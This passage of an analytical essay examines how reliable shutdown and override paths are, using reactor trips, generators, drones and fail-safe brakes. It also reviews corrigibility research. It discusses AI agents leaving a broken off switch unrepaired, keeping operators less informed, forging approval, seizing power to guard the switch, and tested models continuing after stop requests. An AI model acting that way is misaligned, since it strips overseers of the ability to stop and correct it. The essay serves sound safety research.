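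The Westinghouse count starts in 1984 because of a failure the year before at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when the water level in its steam generators fell. The trip system sent its signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator who had seen the falling levels tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, quickly enough to hide the fault. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the events, investigators concentrated on the manual trip and missed the failure of both breakers.

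Three days later, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and this time the reactor kept running for 25 seconds before the operators tripped it. The plant's staff found the cause only after this second failure. Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil was fail-safe in the usual sense, because it opened the breaker when it lost power, while the shunt coil needed power to open it. The automatic system used only the undervoltage coil, whose latch had jammed in both breakers. The manual switch also used the shunt coil, which worked.

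The undervoltage coil was fail-safe against a loss of power, but not against a worn latch. It failed, and the coil that needed electricity shut down the reactor. A loss of all power would have released the rods whatever the state of the breakers. The manual trip worked because part of its path was different from the automatic one, as we would also expect from the calculation for two contactors.

There had been earlier signs of the shared cause. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance, and says the agency had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that plants had reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed. On January 6, 1983, Salem's other unit had tripped with one half of its trip system out of action, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. If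 two breakers wear in the same way under the same maintenance, the failure of one suggests that the other may fail too.

Afterwards, the NRC required plants of this design to connect the shunt coil to the automatic system and to test the two ways of opening a breaker separately. A test that operates both coils together can pass even if one of them has failed.

Salem also shows how much a reliability figure depends on the years it covers. Adding those two failures to the 1,845 successful trips would raise the estimated failure rate fivefold, to about 1 in 740. Eide and colleagues had a good reason to start in 1984, because the plants had changed the breakers. But a figure calculated in 1982 would also have left out the Salem failures, because they had not happened yet.

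### Backup power

When mains power fails, an override path depends on batteries and generators. Nuclear plants keep unusually full records of their emergency diesel generators. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counted 282 failures to start in 105,430 attempts at US plants from 1998 to 2022, or about 1 in 370. The generators also failed 303 times in 91,980 attempts to take up the load and run for the first hour. After that hour, they failed 263 times in 252,074 hours of running, or about once every 960 hours.

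A generator therefore has a 99.7 percent chance of starting, but in a day-long blackout it must also keep running. The combined risk that it fails to start, fails in the first hour or fails in the next 23 hours is about 3 percent. Generators were also out of service for testing or repair about 1.5 percent of the time, so a single generator would fail to cover a day-long blackout roughly 1 time in 22. About six in ten unplanned generator outages lasted longer than eight hours, by which time the pumping station's reservoir would be empty.

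More than 95 percent of the recorded starts were tests, which raises the question of whether tests predict what happens in a real power cut. Ma compared the two for 2003 to 2022, counting only emergencies in which a generator had to supply power:

| Stage | Real demands | Failures expected from the overall record | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Take up the load | 347 | 1.1 | 1 |
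| Keep running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The real emergencies went at least as well as the tests suggested. This is good evidence that testing is useful, and that reliability need not fall as much in an emergency as it did in the invented blackout. However, the evidence covers only the kinds of power cut that occurred in those twenty years, and none was caused by a flood like the one at Fukushima in 2011.

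Nuclear plants install several generators so that they still have emergency power if one fails. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) modeled the complete emergency power systems of 93 US reactors, leaving out repairs and other human action. In a 24-hour loss of grid power, the average chance of system failure was 3 in 1,000 for reactors that needed one of two generators, 1.3 in 1,000 for those that needed one of three, and about 0.4 in 1,000 for those that needed one of four or more. If three generators each failed independently 1 time in 22, all three would fail about once in 11,000 blackouts, but the model's average for one-of-three systems is about once in 780. Shared causes and shared equipment, such as cooling water, explain much of the gap, though the average also covers some very different plants.

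Few generators at pumping stations or mobile masts receive this much attention. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* analyzes two large sets of operating data on the smaller generators that serve hospitals, airports and military bases. It finds that the usual reliability measures don't predict how these generators will perform in a grid outage. A useful measure also has to include whether the generator is available when the outage begins and whether it keeps running.

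### When everyone asks for help at once

In the hypothetical blackout, the operator's reliability stayed at 99 percent, which was optimistic. She supervises thirteen sites, and one storm can set off alarms at all of them. If each site needs five minutes of her attention, she can deal with only four in the twenty minutes before the reservoir overflows. Even if she made no mistakes, she would reach the other nine too late, and the last would wait an hour.

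Self-driving taxi companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Their *remote assistance* staff respond to requests from vehicles that cannot determine how to proceed. Suppose a company has 1,200 cars on the road and 40 staff, who each handle a request in 30 seconds. They can clear 80 requests a minute. On a normal evening each car sends one request every half hour, or 40 a minute across the fleet, so the staff are busy half the time and answer almost at once.

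A power cut then darkens the traffic lights, and each car needs help every ten minutes. Requests arrive at 120 a minute and are cleared at 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute. If the backlog kept growing at that rate, 400 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to need help would wait five minutes.

In practice the backlog grows more and more slowly, because the fleet is finite and a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. The backlog passes about 250 cars in the first ten minutes and levels off at 400, when the remaining 800 cars generate only 80 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. By then a third of the fleet is standing in the road, in the way of other drivers.

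The result also depends on how hard the questions are. If a junction without lights takes a minute to sort out instead of 30 seconds, the same staff clear only 40 requests a minute, and the backlog levels off only when 800 cars have stopped, each for about twenty minutes. A company that had measured response times on a hundred normal evenings would have found nothing wrong and would not have expected the backlog. Robotaxis stalled in a real backlog in December 2025.

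### Lost links to military drones

Military drones are a closer comparison than reactors for the pumping station's operator, because their pilots depend on a radio or satellite link for everything they do. Sometimes that link fails permanently. On May 13, 2009, a Predator lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and never came back to base. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) values the loss at about $3.9 million. On September 4, 2017, another Predator lost its link while flying normally at 13,000 feet. The crew worked through the emergency checklist without success, and U.S. Air Force investigators never found the wreckage. In September 2009, an armed Reaper flew across Afghanistan out of its handlers' control until American fighter jets shot it down, according to UAS Vision's *194 US Military UAS Class A Accidents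 Since 2001*.

The title of that article gives the sample size, 194 accidents of the most serious class. A designer needs to know what share of lost links end in a crash, and calculating that requires a count of all the flights on which the link dropped and nothing happened. A list of crashes leaves those flights out, so it can show only what share of crashes followed a lost link.

Many lost links may end without a crash. An Air Force spokesman told Inside Defense that a lost link does not necessarily mean a loss of control, because the aircraft carry pre-programmed flight paths. Ten crashes would mean that this fallback worked 99.9 percent of the time if links dropped 10,000 times, but only half the time if they dropped twenty times. The crash count is also uncertain. Drone Wars UK warns that its *Drone crash database*, which draws on official investigations, leaked documents and press reports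 since 2007, is almost certainly incomplete.

The drone record therefore shows that fallbacks for lost links sometimes fail, even when nothing else appears to be wrong with the aircraft, but it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate.

### Rare events and new software

Reactor trips are unusually well documented, but there are too few of them to confirm very low failure rates. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. The Westinghouse reactors together had about 150 unplanned trips a year, so they would need nearly two thousand years. The rate of unplanned trips also fell by about 90 percent between 1984 and 1995, so plants produce less evidence about their emergency systems as they become safer.

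Engineers fill the gap with models, but their estimates vary widely. Eide and colleagues list three early estimates for reactor trip systems, made from overall operating records between 1973 and 1978. The highest is 37 times the lowest, mainly because the analysts made different choices about which reactors and failures to include. Later estimates for individual Westinghouse plants differ by a factor of 150, which Eide and colleagues attribute more to modeling assumptions and generic data than to real differences between the plants. Before 1969, regulators had thought a given reactor would fail to trip less than once in a million years, based on how many duplicate parts it had. They had left out shared causes of failure, which turned out to account for almost all of the risk.

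Failure rates for contactors, breakers and generators still apply to those parts of the override path when AI runs the equipment, because a contactor opens in the same way whether it is disconnecting an AI agent or a timer. These rates don't help estimate how often an agent will need to be stopped. The formula λT/2 describes parts that break at a steady rate and that a test can restore to working order, so it doesn't fit software flaws, which are present from installation and stay harmless until a particular situation triggers them. When the supplier replaces the model, the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one's reliability.

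Using copies of the same agent also makes a very high shared fraction likely. If the water company installs the same agent at all thirteen stations, a pattern of readings that makes it misbehave at one station can do so at every station with similar readings, which in a storm will be most of them. The operator could then have thirteen agents misbehaving at once and only enough time to stop four.

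## Whether an AI should keep its own off switch working

The operator of the pumping station may not find out that her stop command is broken until she needs it. The agent is more likely to notice, because it runs beside the equipment all night and can detect that the modem has dropped off the network or that a contactor no longer responds. Whether it would do anything about the fault depends on the goals its designers gave it. Most of the theory of AI shutdown deals instead with whether an AI would obey a stop command that reaches it.

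### Obeying the button and looking after it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term for an AI that tolerates or assists correction by its programmers, and listed four conditions for it. The AI must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

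The repair condition requires more than obedience. Suppose the agent follows the rule "when the stop signal arrives, stop". If the button's wire has corroded, no signal arrives, so an agent that pumps all night has still followed the rule, which gives it no reason to keep the wire working.

An agent may neglect the wire even if its goals include shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues examine a design called utility indifference, which gives the agent one goal for normal operation and another for after somebody presses the button. A correction is added to the second score so that the agent expects the same total either way, and so has no incentive to prevent a press. Suppose the stop signal reaches the agent, but the wire that carries it on to the third pump has corroded, and a repair would cost one point's worth of pumping:

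| | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody does | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |
| Repair the wire | 99 | 0 | +99 | 99 |

The correction cancels the thousand-point loss, so the agent leaves the wire alone. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't set back its normal goal even slightly to keep its shutdown working.

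Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later variant, causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both cases at once and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. In effect, it adds the first two columns, which gives −900 for leaving the wire and 99 for repairing it, so it repairs the wire. But this incentive covers only the path from the operator's command to the pumps. The agent has no incentive to keep her properly informed, so it could still leave a faulty level display unrepaired.

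Later work has given the repair condition little attention. Even the five formal requirements in *Corrigibility* omit it, and Thorstad (2026) quotes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* but treats it as beyond the paper's scope.

### The off-switch game

An agent might still want a working switch because the operator knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that tries to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

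Say the agent plans to run all three pumps at full speed while electricity is cheap. If the old water main is sound, this is worth 10 to the company. If the main is weak, it will burst and cost the company 20. The agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the main is sound. The operator has read the inspection report and knows whether it is.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
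- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she will stop the plan if the main is weak.

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative, here 7 − 1 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ ≥ 0 whenever the human chooses rationally, and that Δ > 0 if the robot also thinks its plan could turn out good or bad.

The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 46 percent of the time. But an agent that is 98 percent sure of the main expects 9.4 from acting and 9.8 − 10.2*e* from waiting, so it would bypass an operator who errs more than about 4 percent of the time. Making the agent less certain can also go too far. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*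 (2017) points out that a robot that is too unsure defers so much that it is of little use.

An agent has reason to wait for a human's answer only if that answer depends on whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision with a lightning strike, which switches the robot off at random. If the human's replies came at random, waiting would never be worth more than the better of acting and switching off. A communication link that garbles the replies therefore removes the agent's reason to wait.

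### When the operator sees less than the agent

The operator in that example knows everything relevant, which is rarely true of somebody watching thirteen sites on a screen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

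| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can base her decision only on her own version. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees if she has 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 7/4. So under the best policy, the AI sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the AI.

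Garber and colleagues show that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make all the decisions. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive. In some games the AI defers less after the human gets better information, and in others it defers less when the human can send fewer messages, as over a failing link. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice. They also assume a single decision, a rational human and no penalty for getting an answer.

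One of their results is that giving the human more information can lower the payoff she and the AI share if she ignores what she could infer from the fact that the AI asked her. The AI then has an incentive to keep her less informed, which could include not repairing a broken display.

### Control that reaches the pumps

Carey and Everitt define human control by three properties, which cover most of the override path. *Obedience* means that the system shuts down with probability 1 if the operator requests a stop. *Vigilance* means that she requests a stop whenever her information implies that stopping is better than continuing. *Caution* means that shutting the system down does no harm on average. They prove that when all three hold, the system is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least zero.

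Obedience depends on the pumps as well as the agent. It requires that shutdown follow the operator's request, so it fails if a corroded wire prevents shutdown, even if the agent does all it can. Vigilance requires only that the operator make the right choice on the information she has. She can meet that requirement and the reservoir can still overflow because of a sensor fault that nobody had reason to suspect.

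Obedience is hard to guarantee over a link that can fail. The agent can be certain of stopping whenever she asks only if it stops every time the link fails, as it would under a lease. Caution then requires those stops to be harmless on average. Because this is only an average, the company could meet the condition over a year of ordinary dropouts and still leave the hydrants without water on the night of the warehouse fire.

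Carey and Everitt define a weaker property for periods without supervision, called *shutdown alignment*, which means that the agent shuts down when it should, whether or not anybody tells it to. This doesn't depend on a working link to the operator, but the agent has to judge correctly what she would want, and it may disregard her if she changes her mind.

### A separate goal for the switch

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes preserving access to the off switch a separate goal for the agent. The agent has five goals, in descending order of weight: defer to the human, preserve access to the switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for violating a safety goal.

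The agent's score for the switch goal is

−| *p*<sub>before</sub> − *p*<sub>after</sub> |,

where *p* is its estimate of the probability that the switch works. If it cuts a wire that has a 95 percent chance of working, it loses 0.95. But the formula penalizes improvements too. Repairing a wire that has a 30 percent chance of working, so that it has a 95 percent chance, costs the agent 0.65. It would do better to leave the broken switch as it is.

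The truth goal doesn't require a report, because it penalizes false statements and an agent that says nothing about the wire makes none. Taken literally, the five goals therefore require neither repair nor a report. Nayebi's restatement of corrigibility omits that condition, so he does not set out to prove it. His more permissive definition for longer interactions forbids moves that increase the expected loss of control compared with doing nothing, which would allow a repair without requiring one.

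For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent pursuing these goals exactly will wait for approval, leave the switch's expected reliability unchanged and tell the truth. Another theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation over many rounds with imperfectly learned goals, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the present one. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is more than four times the fourth goal's weight. One of those margins is smaller than that goal's weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, and γ below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future so steeply hardly plans at all. The upper limit also grows at least ninefold with each extra round, and the agent at the pumping station makes a new decision every few minutes.

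Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. Checking over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

### No objection, or no link

All these games assume that the human's answer arrives. If the station's agent asks to run three pumps and gets no reply, the operator may have no objection, may be asleep, or may never have received the request. A heartbeat signal would let the agent rule out a dead link, but it wouldn't show whether the operator was asleep or had no objection.

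The agent therefore needs a rule for silence. It could treat silence as consent, treat it as a stop, or do only what people can later reverse. Suppose the reversible choice is to run one pump slowly. This is worth 3 if the main is sound and costs 1 if it is weak, because a crew can mend a small leak. With the same pumping plan as before, the three rules give:

| What silence means | Link failed for an unrelated reason (70% chance the main is sound) | A storm cut the link and may have damaged the main (50%) |
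|---|---|---|
| Consent: run all three pumps | +1 | −5 |
| Stop: leave the pumps off | 0 | 0 |
| Only reversible steps: run one pump slowly | +1.8 | +1 |

An agent that treats silence as consent decides by its own estimate, which the override exists to correct. This rule works worst when the event that cut the link also made the plan more dangerous and the agent hasn't accounted for the added danger.

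The zeros in the second row are correct only if the reservoir can wait until morning. In the fire, stopping could easily be the worst choice in the table. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behavior. The same applies to a rule for what an AI should do when it hears nothing from its operators.

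The reversible option does best here partly because the invented figures assign it little downside. Carey and Everitt suggest making an agent cautious with methods that favor small or reversible effects, since these methods don't require the agent to know exactly what people value. But the designer still has to choose the baseline against which to measure the agent's effects. In Nayebi's model, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, but at the station it lets the reservoir drain, so a better baseline there would be to keep the water level within a safe range.

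The rule for silence also affects whether the agent has a reason to repair the link. Take the agent that is 98 percent sure of the main, and suppose its operator errs one time in ten. Asking her is worth 8.78 and acting alone is worth 9.4. If silence counts as consent, the agent gains 0.62 from a dead modem and has a reason to leave it dead. If silence counts as a stop, the agent loses 8.78 when the modem is dead and has a strong reason to fix it. A designer could use this second rule to encourage repair without adding a separate goal. However, the agent needs permission to pump, and it could get that as well by forging the operator's approval as by repairing the modem.

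### Guarding the switch too well

An agent with a strong reason to keep its switch working also has a reason to control whatever the switch depends on. In a blackout, the station's agent might drain the valve's battery to power the modem, take over a generator that somebody else needs, or break into the mobile company's network to restart a mast. It might even obstruct a technician who wants to disconnect the switch for an hour to replace it. An agent can have such an incentive even if nobody asked for it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds that agents designed to accept correction can gain an incentive to protect the mechanism that makes them correctable.

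Ranking the goals doesn't settle the problem. If improving the switch ranks above pumping, the agent puts raising the switch's reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent ahead of supplying the town's water. Soares and colleagues warn of this danger, saying that an AI told to preserve its shutdown "at all costs" would waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If improving the switch ranks below pumping, the agent skips any repair that would interrupt pumping for long.

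One reply is to penalize side effects. Nayebi suggests that a low-impact goal could protect the power supply. A penalty for changing the supply would then count against seizing a generator. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties, because an agent that still has the underlying incentive will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

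Reporting is a safer duty than repair because the agent can do it without taking control of anything. If the link is down, a report may not get through, but the missing heartbeats will already have alerted the control room. Reports are most useful for faults that nobody else can see, such as a stuck contactor. If the agent detected every hidden fault in the station's contactor and staff repaired it within a day, the contactor would fail on about 0.003 percent of demands, instead of the 1 percent expected with yearly tests.

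The company could also allow a few fixed repairs, such as restarting the modem or switching it to a second mobile network, and leave the rest to its staff. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at every site where somebody could halt it. That would give people a reason to look after the switch whatever the agent's goals are.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes the opposite approach, making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (sealed software environments). The inner one is weak enough that an AI with dangerous abilities could escape it, find an off button outside and press it. A less capable AI would be unable to escape, so it would do its work instead.

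Under this plan, the button must be extremely simple, fast and reliable, and it must actually stop the AI. Otherwise, Conitzer warns, the AI might gather resources to make sure the press had worked, or press the button over and over. A button that failed in a blackout while the AI ran on batteries would create this danger. The AI would have a reason to keep the button working, but for its own use rather than the operator's.

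Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on such an AI and then lose it when it found the button. If the AI ran a town's water supply, this would be an unplanned shutdown. His informal proof that the scheme would work assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous ability, that abilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI presses the button at once, and that people then stop building stronger systems. He calls these assumptions "rather strong".

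### Trials on real models

Researchers have tested whether current models obey stop requests far more than whether they would keep their stop mechanisms working. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), all seven models tested sometimes carried on after a request to stop, generally more often when they couldn't check who had sent it. Several also stopped for fake requests planted in the data they were working on, so a way to verify the sender is useful. But verification then becomes part of the override path, so it must also work during an outage. The same applies to *Corrigibility Transformation*, a method for designing goals so that an agent accepts changes to them through designated channels. If those channels are down, the operator may have no other route that the agent will accept.

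Biyani and colleagues deliver every stop request to the model, so their results don't show whether it would notice a broken switch, report it or repair it within limits. Nayebi outlines ways to measure his five goals in today's language models, but his guarantees rest on proofs. Conitzer offers a proposal without experiments. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. A duty to report should reduce it much less. A simple test of that duty would give an agent an ordinary task, break its stop mechanism where it can see the fault, and record whether it tells anybody.

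## Engineering practice: stops built for bad power and bad links

Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent would keep its own off switch working. Engineers who build trains, reactors and cranes get much of the same protection from simple hardware that stops the machine when it loses power or contact. This works well wherever the machine is safe once stopped, but aircraft, space probes and walking robots need something more complicated.

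### Stops held off by energy

George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, sent compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive to press the brakes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the train lost its air brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, the locomotive keeps the pipe under pressure, and each car stores air in its own tank. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The engineer brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose has the same effect. If the train separates, both parts stop. In 1893, as Perez recounts, Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the train, so that the engineer "can control its speed".

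Engineers call this kind of fail-safe design *de-energize-to-trip*, because energy holds the stop off. The pressure in the pipe works like a heartbeat signal and can mislead in the same way. If a cock in the pipe closes, the cars behind it keep their pressure, and their brakes stay off, whatever the driver does. This happened to an express approaching Washington's Union Station in January 1953, and the train crashed into the concourse.

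Locomotives also carry the older kind of brake, which needs air pressure to stay on. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, a parked oil train was held partly by that brake. Firefighters responding to a small fire shut down the engine that was supplying the air. The pressure leaked out over about an hour, the train rolled down into the town, and 47 people died.

Reactors use the same principle. In a Westinghouse reactor, a blackout drops the control rods into the core within a few seconds. General Electric's rods enter from below, so gravity would pull them the wrong way. When the current fails, valves open and pressurized water, stored in a unit for each rod, pushes the rods up. The stop signal needs no energy, but staff have to maintain the stored pressure that moves the rods. Most reactors of either design don't stay safe for long without power after they stop. Radioactive decay still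 produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat just after shutdown and about half a percent a day later, and pumps have to carry that heat away.

Chemical plants and pipelines use spring-loaded valves. Compressed air holds the main valve open against the spring, and a small electric valve keeps the air in. If either the current or the air fails, the spring shuts the main valve. The designer has to choose which way the spring moves the valve, since a fuel valve should close when power fails and a cooling-water valve should usually open. At the pumping station, a spring-closed valve would close in a blackout without a battery, but it would need a damper because a valve that slams shut sends a pressure surge down the pipe.

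A valve that has stood open for a year can rust in place without anyone noticing, and a spring can't move a rusted valve. Some plants therefore move each valve a small part of the way at regular intervals. The test finds a stuck valve without stopping production, but it can't show that the valve would seal if it closed fully.

### Stops that need energy to act

In a de-energize-to-trip design, any loose wire or blown fuse causes a shutdown. When a needless stop is the greater danger, designers choose *energize-to-trip*, in which the stop acts only when power reaches it. For example, some ships put out engine-room fires by flooding the room with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone inside, so a blown fuse should not release the gas.

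The drawback of energize-to-trip is that faults stay hidden. Suppose the wiring of a trip circuit breaks once every five years. With de-energize-to-trip, each break causes a needless shutdown. With energize-to-trip and a yearly test, a break goes unnoticed until the next test, and the trip would fail on about 10 percent of demands. The usual remedy is to pass a current through the circuit, too weak to trigger the trip, and sound an alarm if the current stops. If a repair then takes a day, the trip is unavailable only about 0.05 percent of the time.

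The monitoring current doesn't help if the power supply fails. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for trip systems, therefore has extra requirements for equipment that doesn't go to its safe state when it loses power. The plant must detect broken circuits, provide a backup supply such as batteries, and detect the loss of power to the equipment. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, a post on an engineers' forum, gives the general rule that a protective system covers every utility it depends on, including electricity, cooling water and compressed air. By that rule, the batteries on Richmond's filter valves were safety equipment.

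A plant can also use both kinds of trip on the same device to protect against both a jammed latch and a loss of power. US reactors of the Salem type have done this since the failures at Salem.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. The last column of the table below follows from the definitions.

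| Category | What happens | Effect of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The blackout is itself a category 0 stop |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then the power goes off | The machine coasts, unless stored energy lasts through the slowdown |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, and the power stays on | The machine also loses its ability to hold its position |

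Category 0 suits a conveyor belt. A heavy roller in a paper mill would keep spinning for minutes if it lost power, so it stops faster under category 1. Category 2 suits a robot arm that pauses with a part in its grip.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, because a machine that still has power can move if its software fails. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, and it must be available at all times and override every other command. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. Under the standard, the emergency stop is a backup to guards and other protection and can't replace them.

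These rules transfer well to AI. If the operator's stop at the pumping station latched this way, the agent could not restart the pumps at its next cycle.

Absolute priority is harder to justify where stopping can do harm. Perez notes that even stopping an escalator can injure riders, because the stop takes effect immediately. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists blocking actions that might start a hazard, whether manual or automatic, as one function of a chemical plant's controls. At such a plant, the controls could correctly block an operator's command.

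### Stop buttons without a wire

A crane operator with a radio handset may stand 50 meters from the crane. The handset sends a coded message several times a second, and the receiver keeps the crane's main contactor closed only while valid messages arrive. If none arrives for a set time, typically about a second, the contactor opens and spring-loaded brakes hold the load. The crane then stays stopped until somebody resets it. The receiver needs only a timer and a way to recognize its own handset, but a flat handset battery can leave a load hanging over a busy yard.

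Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software emergency stop for its four-legged robot Spot. One or more outside computers must check in with the robot, and if any misses its deadline, the robot turns off its motors. At each check-in, the robot sends back a number, and the next check-in must return that number with all its binary digits flipped. A wrong answer doesn't restart the timer, so a backlog of old messages can't keep the robot running, even without accurate clocks. But as with leases that a server renews automatically, the computers can check in without anyone watching.

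The protection also depends on its settings. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) on the main check-in. Since version 3.3 of the software, users can also run the robot without the service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer mechanism that adds a timeout automatically when a program takes a lease on the robot. Both designs leave the owner to work out how long the robot can safely go without contact.

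### Machines that carry on alone

A drone that loses its radio link can't safely switch off in midair, so many small drones climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off, and land. Larger ones follow a programmed route to a holding area and circle there in case the link comes back, while a transponder code warns air traffic controllers. The drone can do this for as long as its battery or fuel lasts. To get home, it needs to know its position and a height that clears every obstacle on the way, and it needs enough energy for the trip.

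The energy a drone needs to fly home depends on the wind. A drone that flies at 10 meters a second, 4 km from home, needs 400 seconds in still air and 1,000 against a wind of 6 meters a second. If its software assumes still air and turns it back only when the battery has 500 seconds left, the drone will come down halfway home in that wind. Jamming is worse, because it can block the satellite navigation signal along with the radio link. The lost-link procedure relies on navigation still working. Without a position fix, the drone can't fly home, so it has to land where it is or drift.

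Space probes handle silence differently, because controllers may command a distant probe only once every few days and short silences are normal. Controllers set the probe's *command-loss timer* to run for days or weeks, and it restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the fault may be on board, so the probe's software works through a fixed list of steps, such as switching to the spare receiver, trying another antenna and turning toward Earth, and waits for a command at each one. To keep going, the probe needs power, a temperature within limits, a working clock and a way to find Earth, usually from the positions of the Sun and stars.

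In April 1978, controllers busy with another probe let a week pass without sending Voyager 2 a command. An onboard timer ran out and switched the probe from its working receiver to the spare, which had a fault nobody knew about. The probe later switched back to the main receiver, which then failed for good. The controllers had to wait about another week for the timer to select the spare again, and Voyager 2 used it to fly past four planets. The timer's first switch was unnecessary, because the controllers had neglected to send a command, but without the timer the probe would have been lost.

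A command-loss timer has no goals or judgment, but it meets the repair condition for corrigibility in a limited way. At the pumping station, the controller could restart the modem after five minutes without a lease, try a second mobile network after ten, and keep alternating. This fixed list won't restore contact if the mast is dead, but it prevents the controller from trying anything else, such as seizing somebody else's generator.

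### Getting back into a computer network

Staff normally repair a large computer network over the network itself, so a bad change can lock them out of the equipment they need to fix. *Out-of-band access* gives them another way in. In each equipment room, a small computer connects to the maintenance ports of the routers and servers, and staff reach it over a mobile modem or a line from another carrier. Many servers also contain a separate management processor, which runs as long as the server has electricity. Staff can use it to restart the server or shut it down even if the main software has crashed or is an AI agent that no longer responds.

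The second access path needs its own cable, power, login system and means of looking up addresses. Companies tend to discover a shared dependency during an outage, as Meta did in 2021 when its normal and out-of-band access failed together. If an AI agent holds the passwords for the management processors, the path isn't independent of the agent either.

Out-of-band access helps people repair a service, while a second design keeps the service running in the meantime. Many large services separate the machines that do the work from the system that changes their settings. If the settings system fails, the machines keep using the last good settings they received. In the internet's address directory, for example, a secondary name server that can't reach the primary one keeps answering from its last copy until a time limit runs out, often after two to four weeks.

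The service can't count on adding servers while the settings system is down, so it needs spares beforehand. If it needs six servers across three sites, two per site are enough on an ordinary day. To survive the loss of a site without making any changes, it needs three per site, or nine in total.

This design has a serious drawback if a stop command is one of the settings, because an AI agent will keep working with its last permissions when the settings system fails. Keeping the old settings lets a hospital's software run through the outage, but it also prevents operators from stopping a faulty agent. A company can reduce the conflict by letting ordinary settings persist and putting the agent's authority on a lease, which expires unless renewed.

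### Robots that fall when the power goes

A walking robot combines several of these difficulties. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Two-legged robots stay upright only by constant correction. If one fails completely, it is likely to tumble or slump, and it could trap a child or a pet underneath. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor warns that a category 0 stop can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot can no longer catch itself.

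The problem is easier for four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* says that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and encourages programmers to use a setting that makes the robot stop and sit down before cutting the power, which is a category 1 stop.

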